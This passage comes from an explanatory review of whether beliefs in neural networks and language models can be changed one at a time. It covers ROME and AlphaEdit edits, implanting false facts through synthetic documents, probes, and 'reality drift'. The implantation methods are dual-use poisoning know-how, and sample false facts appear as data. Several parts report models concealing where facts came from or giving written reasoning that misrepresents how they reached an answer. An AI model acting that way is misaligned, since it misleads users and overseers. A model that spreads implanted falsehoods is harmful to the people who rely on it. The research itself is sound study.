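| Whole units | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| After a rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| After a general linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The rotation and the linear map show that the two tasks in the tanh networks are separable. Someone who studied only single units would conclude otherwise, since even a search for a better way to sort the units raised the index only to 0.08. The fact that two functions share units therefore doesn't imply that they can't be disabled separately. Ramsey and colleagues relied on a similar inference when they concluded from overlapping storage that representations have no separate causal roles.

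A flexible enough map might create a separation that wasn't in the network, so Saha and colleagues ran controls on ten networks that judged either motion or colour. The learned maps gave an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts gave about 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.01.

Separating tasks is much coarser than separating single beliefs. The method failed when two tasks shared their main computation. Comparing two stimuli side by side and comparing them with a delay in between gave an index of 0.000 in the tanh networks, even with the most favourable settings. Comparing them while ignoring a distraction gave 0.002. Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train feed into the same reasoning about whether the butler is lying, so they may be more like these pairs than like the unrelated tasks.

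Separating beliefs also becomes harder as their number grows. Network A's hidden layer has only four independent directions, so it can't give each of 16 propositions its own. Larger networks can use many nearly orthogonal directions, but removing one of these also slightly changes the others. Saha and colleagues separated two functions at a time, and they had labelled examples of both.

They also separated grammar from meaning in language models. One part of a model's activity was better at finding sentences with the same grammatical structure, and another was better at finding paraphrases. But they didn't test what the model could no longer do when either part was removed, so this shows that the information is separable, not that the model uses it separately. Information that can be read from a network's activity may have little effect on its output. In the networks that judged motion and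 colour, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

### Reading beliefs from an AI system

If distributed networks do have separable beliefs, it should be possible to list them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes this as a research goal. It aims to explain an AI system by its propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true or having it as a goal. The explanation has to identify whole propositions and not only the active concepts, because "kill" and "humans" would be active in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". It also has to identify the system's attitude to each proposition, because a system that predicts a war is very different from one that wants to start it.

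Chalmers imagines a "thought logging" program that records a system's attitudes over time, such as the goal of winning a chess game and 80% confidence that a certain move would win it. The log couldn't list every attitude, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers would record only the most important attitudes, or only those that are currently active. He places active judgments in a network's activity and inactive beliefs in its weights, which answers Ramsey and colleagues' objection that activity patterns don't last.

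A more ambitious version would record which attitudes led to which others. Ramsey and colleagues raised this question about Clouseau and said it had no clear meaning in a network like theirs.

Some methods can already identify single propositions in restricted settings. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a probe, a simple program that reads information from a network's activity, to tell whether a square held a black or a white tile. When they changed the activity so that the probe read white instead of black, the network's moves changed to fit a board with a white tile on that square. This comes close to altering one belief and observing its effects. But the belief was about the current state of a game, and the researchers could train the probe only because they knew the true position of every tile.

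Feng and colleagues used probes that combine concepts into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". In the language models they studied, the patterns for a person's name and the country they live in have matching values in a small part of the activity space. These values act as a kind of shared tag that keeps the facts separate when the model represents two at once, a problem that tensor products solve in a different way.

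Other methods are less suited to finding beliefs. Chalmers thinks sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts than propositions, and he rules out the possibility that every proposition has its own feature. The reasoning a language model writes before answering is already in sentences, but it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

Chalmers thinks a network can have propositional attitudes without an architecture built around them. Soru (2026) argues in *Semantic Bayesian World Models* that AI needs such an architecture. The proposed system stores explicit propositions, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' theorem. To judge whether a person at the gate late in the evening is a courier or a burglar, for example, a home-security program combines the local burglary rate, the carrier's delivery times and the household's orders. If the household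 cancels an order, the program changes one stored probability and recalculates the risk of a burglary, and anyone can check which belief changed the result.

In the terms used for the moon model, this design treats the content of a belief as discrete and confidence in it as continuous. Soru argues that language models attach their confidence to wordings, not propositions, and predicts that they can't reach superhuman intelligence unless they organise knowledge in this more explicit way. Soru reports no experiments but says what would refute the prediction. A language model would have to give consistent probabilities when researchers paraphrased or translated a question, and apply them correctly to every case that a belief implies. Soru also allows that parts of such a system may already exist inside a model's weights.

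Even explicit propositions can't always change one at a time. Soru requires that a proposition never be more probable than anything it implies. If a camera system is 90% confident that an object is a cup but 60% confident that it is a container, at least one number has to change, and the smallest overall adjustment moves both to 75%. As in a distributed network, changing one belief can change another, but here logic determines which beliefs affect each other.

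## What happens when one fact is changed in a language model

Researchers can change one fact in a language model and then check what else has changed. Nobody can do this with Clouseau by removing his belief about the train and leaving his belief about the hotel in place. If the model's beliefs have propositional modularity, its answers about unrelated things should stay the same, while anything that follows from the new fact should change with it. Editing methods that do well on one of these two tests tend to do badly on the other.

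### Rewriting one association

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They treated one weight matrix in a multilayer perceptron as a linear associative memory, like the rose and steak network. The matrix W receives a pattern called a key and turns it into a pattern called a value:

Wk = v

Suppose a researcher wants a model to complete "The capital of France is" with "Rome". ROME takes three steps:

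1. Record the pattern that enters W at the last token of the subject, "France". This is the key, k*.
2. Search for an output pattern, v*, that would make the rest of the model answer "Rome". This step leaves the weights alone.
3. Add a change Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k* ≈ v*.

For a key of length 1, the smallest change that works is

Δ = (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of the same pattern, which is what "rank one" means. The same change moves the output for any other key k by

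(v* − Wk*)(k*·k)

As with chimpanzees and gorillas, if the keys for France and Spain had an overlap of 0.6, an edit to the fact about France would move the output for Spain 60% as far as the output for France. This is not specific to transformers, since any linear transformation can serve as an associative memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to a language model with a different architecture.

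Researchers design editing methods to limit these side effects. Meng and colleagues followed ROME with MEMIT, which can write thousands of facts. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), MEMIT spreads each change over several layers and computes weights that retrieve the new values while preserving existing associations as well as possible. It edits the lowest layer first and then records the keys again, because changing one layer changes the input to every later layer.

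AlphaEdit, a newer method by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, restricts the change to directions that don't affect the outputs for a set of protected keys. In a two-dimensional example, suppose the key for France is (1, 0) and the key for Spain, which is protected, is (0.6, 0.8). If the pattern (1, −0.75) replaces k*ᵀ in the formula for Δ, the output for France still changes completely, but the output for Spain doesn't change, because (1 × 0.6) − (0.75 × 0.8) = 0. However, the change is larger, so it can disturb unprotected facts more. The output for a third country with the key (0.8, −0.6) would move 80% as far as the output for France under the simple edit, but it moves 125% as far under this one. If the protected keys span all of the layer's dimensions, any change affects the output for at least one of them. A layer can store far more facts than it has dimensions, so this method can't protect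 all of them perfectly.

### Related facts that stay behind

Someone who learned that Rome had become the capital of France would also expect French ministers to work there. A model edited to store this fact may not draw that inference. When asked which country Rome is the capital of, the model starts from the key for Rome, but the edit changed the association for France.

Overlap between keys doesn't solve this problem, because facts with similar keys don't necessarily follow from one another. The key for Spain may be much closer to the key for France than the key for a French ministry is, even though the fact about the ministry is the one that should change. Protecting other keys makes the problem worse, since it can block wanted consequences along with unwanted ones.

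In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues built a set of tests for these "ripple effects". *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports the group's conclusion that edited models fail to capture these effects.

If an edit changes one of a model's answers but has no effect on its other answers or its behaviour, the new answer is closer to a memorised phrase than to a belief, even though the edit looks like a perfect particulate change.

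### How deeply a model can believe a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed a way to measure this difference. They use "belief depth" for the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. The facts came in four grades of plausibility:

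| Grade | Example of a false fact | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
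| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic knowledge |

For each fact, the researchers used a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. The description specified details that a single sentence would leave open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the Earth's year might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. An instruction to change one fact is therefore often incomplete, even in principle.

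They then compared three methods. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and wrote them into the weights with AlphaEdit. For synthetic document finetuning, another model generated about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, that presupposed the false fact. The researchers trained Llama to predict the text of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

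The researchers tested generality by asking about the fact only indirectly. For example, if the model had learned that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then used a separate model to classify whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

Prompting and synthetic document finetuning both did well on these tests, except that egregiously false facts had less influence on practical tasks. Direct editing did poorly. One of the false facts was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should add psychology courses, the model finetuned on synthetic documents recommended them and cited the invented research. The directly edited model gave arguments for and against without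 mentioning the research.

AlphaEdit was not designed for facts this complicated. It takes its key from the model's activity at the last token of the subject, but that activity also reflects everything earlier in the sentence. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and if enough context is added to identify it, the key represents that context as well as the subject. Slocum and colleagues tried many more rewordings of each claim, but this didn't consistently help. In their experiments, separate edits didn't produce a coherent belief, though a better editing method might.

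### Beliefs under pressure

Prompting did much worse when the researchers challenged the model. They told the model it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that stated the false fact, and had another model argue with it over several turns. Synthetic document finetuning held up well in all these tests for most facts, but not for some egregious ones.

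One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections, which they actually rejected. When told that its answer contained a false belief, the prompted model corrected the result of the vote. The model trained on documents identified a minor detail as doubtful and repeated that the amendment had passed.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, switched from one answer to the other during its reasoning at most 10% of the time. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350 °F was common advice for cakes, but it still chose 450 °F instead of averaging the two. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning their firmly held beliefs.

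The change to the law of gravity was less stable. The finetuned model solved physics problems using a false inverse-cube law, under which doubling the distance between two objects reduces their attraction to an eighth instead of a quarter. But when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated this law, it could identify the law as false. The model seems to have kept both laws and used one or the other depending on the question. Similarly, people can remember a correction and still use the original claim when they explain a warehouse fire.

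Another explanation is that a request to find an error is evidence that there is one. A model with moderate confidence in the inverse-cube law could reasonably use it in a physics problem, then identify it as the most likely mistake when asked to find one. The same request usually didn't lead models to identify more plausible false facts, so conflict with other knowledge clearly matters. But the experiment doesn't show whether a model has two competing beliefs or one uncertain belief.

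These tests are also poorly suited to detecting answers that blend the two facts. The researchers discarded answers that the judge found ambiguous, and these might well have included blends.

### Signs of belief in the model's activity

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activity to tell true statements from false ones on unrelated topics. When applied to the implanted facts, the probes usually classed the false version as true and the true version as false, whether the facts had been implanted by prompting or by synthetic document finetuning. The most egregious facts were again the exception. Prompted beliefs passed this test even though they collapsed under pressure, so passing it is weak evidence of a deep belief.

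A harder test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, included 20 topics they had not edited, and trained probes specifically to pick out the falsehoods. Each probe was trained on 59 topics and tested on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They could not distinguish genuine knowledge from the falsehoods set after the training data ended, or from three of the five about earlier events.

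The probes' ability to detect a claim doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words that express surprise, and the probes may have picked up traces of that style. One of the probes also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which would be consistent with the model storing an implausible claim partly as a supposition.

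### Why documents work better than edits

Slocum and colleagues usually allowed updates of rank 64, but they also tried rank-one updates, the kind that ROME uses. These worked much less well after one pass through the documents, but implanted strong beliefs after ten. A very simple change to each weight matrix can therefore be enough if training has found the right one, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference between the methods. ROME and AlphaEdit search for a change that produces a particular answer, whereas training on documents rewards a change that helps the model predict thousands of different uses of the fact.

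With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, greater variety among them barely affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the tests of generality. Varied examples also helped in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, where they protected older facts. Although the documents were all in English, the model gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This counts against Soru's view that language models attach confidence only to wordings, at least for facts that a model was trained on in many forms.

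A fact's prior plausibility, measured by the probability the model gave to the false answer, explained about 60% of the variation in most of the results. The apparent reliability of the documents mattered much less. Even a warning at the top of each document that its contents were false reduced belief only for egregious facts. But when the researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false fact was true, it didn't hold the belief afterwards. Training on the same content can therefore produce either belief or pretence, depending on what the model learns to do with that content.

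### Facts supplied in the prompt

A fact in the prompt is part of the model's current activity, so a researcher can replace it without changing the weights. This would be an ideal way to change beliefs one at a time if models used such facts the same way they use facts learned in training.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe false facts stated in its prompt. They put a fact between special markers, followed it with a document that presupposed the fact, and trained the model to predict only the document. The main version of this training used about 1,000 facts and nearly 500,000 documents. It also included true facts, and ordinary questions with no fact or an irrelevant one, to teach the model to use a marked fact only where it was relevant.

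They then tested facts that the model had never seen in training. An answer counted as belief only if it followed the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences and estimates, the trained model's results were often close to those of a model that had learned the particular fact through synthetic document finetuning. But the trained model was easier to argue out of its answers. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, mostly followed the facts while citing the prompt as their source.

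Sutradhar and Roger reduced these citations by rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt. They acknowledge that this may have taught it to hide the source without changing how much it believed. They therefore also looked inside the model, using a tool called a Jacobian lens that translates activity in the middle layers into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" were among the top ten just after the model had read a fact:

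| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | Another model's false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept marked facts | False | 0.013 |

Each finetuned model stopped registering the false fact it was trained on as false but still registered the others, as it would have to if the beliefs were separate. The separation isn't complete, because the count for the other false facts was about 40% lower than in the original model. Finetuning on one falsehood may have made the models somewhat less likely to register falsehoods in general.

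### Made-up things that start to seem real

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured a side effect of this kind. They gave models questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

belief = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)]

They averaged this over several wordings and system prompts, and adjusted it for the length of the endings. The test covered 50 real people, places and things, 49 from well-known fiction and 47 that the researchers had made up. None of them appeared in the training documents as something the model was supposed to start believing in. The separation between real and made-up entities is

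separation = average belief in real entities − average belief in made-up entities

and "reality drift" is how much of that separation a model loses in training.

Developers normally train a base model to predict large amounts of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. In their main experiments, Nutter and colleagues used two methods to train Qwen3-14B on four sets of synthetic documents about an invented AI company. In "native" training, they trained the post-trained model on the documents, which is the usual practice and the one Slocum and colleagues followed. In "grafting", they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting change in its weights to the post-trained model.

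They repeated the comparison with five false facts, including that Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a programming textbook. The table gives the separation on a scale of 100.

| Documents | Before training | Native | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented AI company | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Five false facts | 87.3 | 67.4 | 80.5 |

Both methods implanted belief in the invented company equally well, but native training also raised the average probability the model gave to made-up entities being real from 6% to 59%. The probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55% after native training and to 25% after grafting.

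These percentages come from a choice between two endings, so they may overstate the beliefs the model would express in conversation. When Nutter and colleagues let it write its own answers, belief in famous fictional entities after native training was 30%, compared with 53% for the same sample by the original measure. Belief in made-up entities was 58%, almost as high as by the original measure, so the test format alone doesn't explain the drift.

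Grafting does not always produce the belief without the drift. With the five false facts, the grafted model's answers fitted the false fact 82% of the time, compared with 93% after native training. The difference in drift remained when the researchers compared the grafted model with an earlier native checkpoint that had about the same level of belief. In another model, OLMo-3-32B, grafting preserved nearly all the separation but raised belief in the invented company to only 48%, compared with 93% after native training.

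Sutradhar and Roger found similar drift in models that had each learned a single false fact. They used Qwen3-8B and compared 24 invented entities with 24 real ones of the same types. On average over 25 models, the separation between real and invented entities fell from 0.938 to 0.620. Belief in the invented entities rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while belief in the real ones rose only from 0.946 to 0.963. The separation for well-known fiction fell much less, from 0.992 to 0.925. Apparently the models could still rely on what they knew about Hogwarts, but they had no specific knowledge about an imaginary mineral called orrenite.

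### Damage or generalisation

One explanation for the drift is that the new training damages the model, in a milder version of catastrophic interference. Nutter and colleagues favour this explanation, and suggest that native training disrupts what post-training taught the model, while grafting mostly avoids this. In the false-fact experiment, native training also reduced the model's average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and tool use from 79 to 64, whereas grafting left it at 78.

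The other explanation is that the model generalises from the documents. Because they repeatedly describe something unfamiliar as real, the model may learn that unfamiliar names generally refer to real things. The same kind of generalisation lets a network extend what it has learned about chimpanzees to gorillas, but here it does harm.

A control experiment by Nutter and colleagues helps to weigh the two. They put a short tag at the start of every document, without training the model to produce the tag itself. The model could then connect what it learned from the documents with the tag, which was absent from the test questions. They also tested the tagged version with the change to its weights scaled up by half. These are the averages for native training on the four document sets:

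| Version | Belief in the invented company | Belief in made-up entities | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 95 | 59 | 31 |
| Tag | 92 | 28 | 60 |
| Tag, change scaled up by half | 94 | 70 | 19 |

The tag halved belief in made-up entities but hardly affected belief in the company. So the specific belief doesn't depend on the general credulity, and a cue can partly confine that credulity to one kind of text. This is easier to explain as a learned habit than as damage, because damage should depend less on a label. Sutradhar and Roger's model, which learned to accept facts only between markers, also kept more of its separation (0.842) than the single-fact models.

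The drift returned when the researchers scaled up the change to the weights, which suggests that the tag had weakened the habit outside the documents without removing it. This evidence is ambiguous because scaling up the change also damaged the model, lowering its average score on an instruction-following test from 78% to 67%. The tag had also reduced the documents' influence on the model's behaviour more generally, so some of its benefit may come from a weaker update.

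Timing also distinguishes drift from damage. With one document set, the separation fell to 35 after half a pass through the documents and was still 37 after four passes. Over the same period, the model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 56% to 49%. If drift were simply accumulated damage, it should have kept growing as the score fell. In Sutradhar and Roger's single-fact models, scores on three tests of general ability stayed within normal variation even though the models had become much more willing to accept invented entities.

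The generalisation account has more trouble explaining the effect of training order. Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on one of the document sets, then ran their own fairly small course of post-training. The resulting model believed in the invented company, but its belief in made-up entities was only 5 points higher than that of a comparison model that had never seen the documents. If the documents make a model credulous, something in the later training must have corrected that. This is possible, since answering questions well requires a model to tell real things from invented ones, but nobody has shown that it happened.

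The drift looks mostly like generalisation, and the loss of general ability looks like damage that often accompanies it. A better test would use documents containing falsehoods only about well-known things, which would not teach a model to trust unfamiliar names. The experiment with five false facts comes close, since Ed Sheeran and Queen Elizabeth II are well known, and its drift was smaller. About a third of that drift came from lower confidence in real entities, which looks more like damage or general confusion. But half of the training material was ordinary text and conversations, which may have limited the drift whatever its cause.
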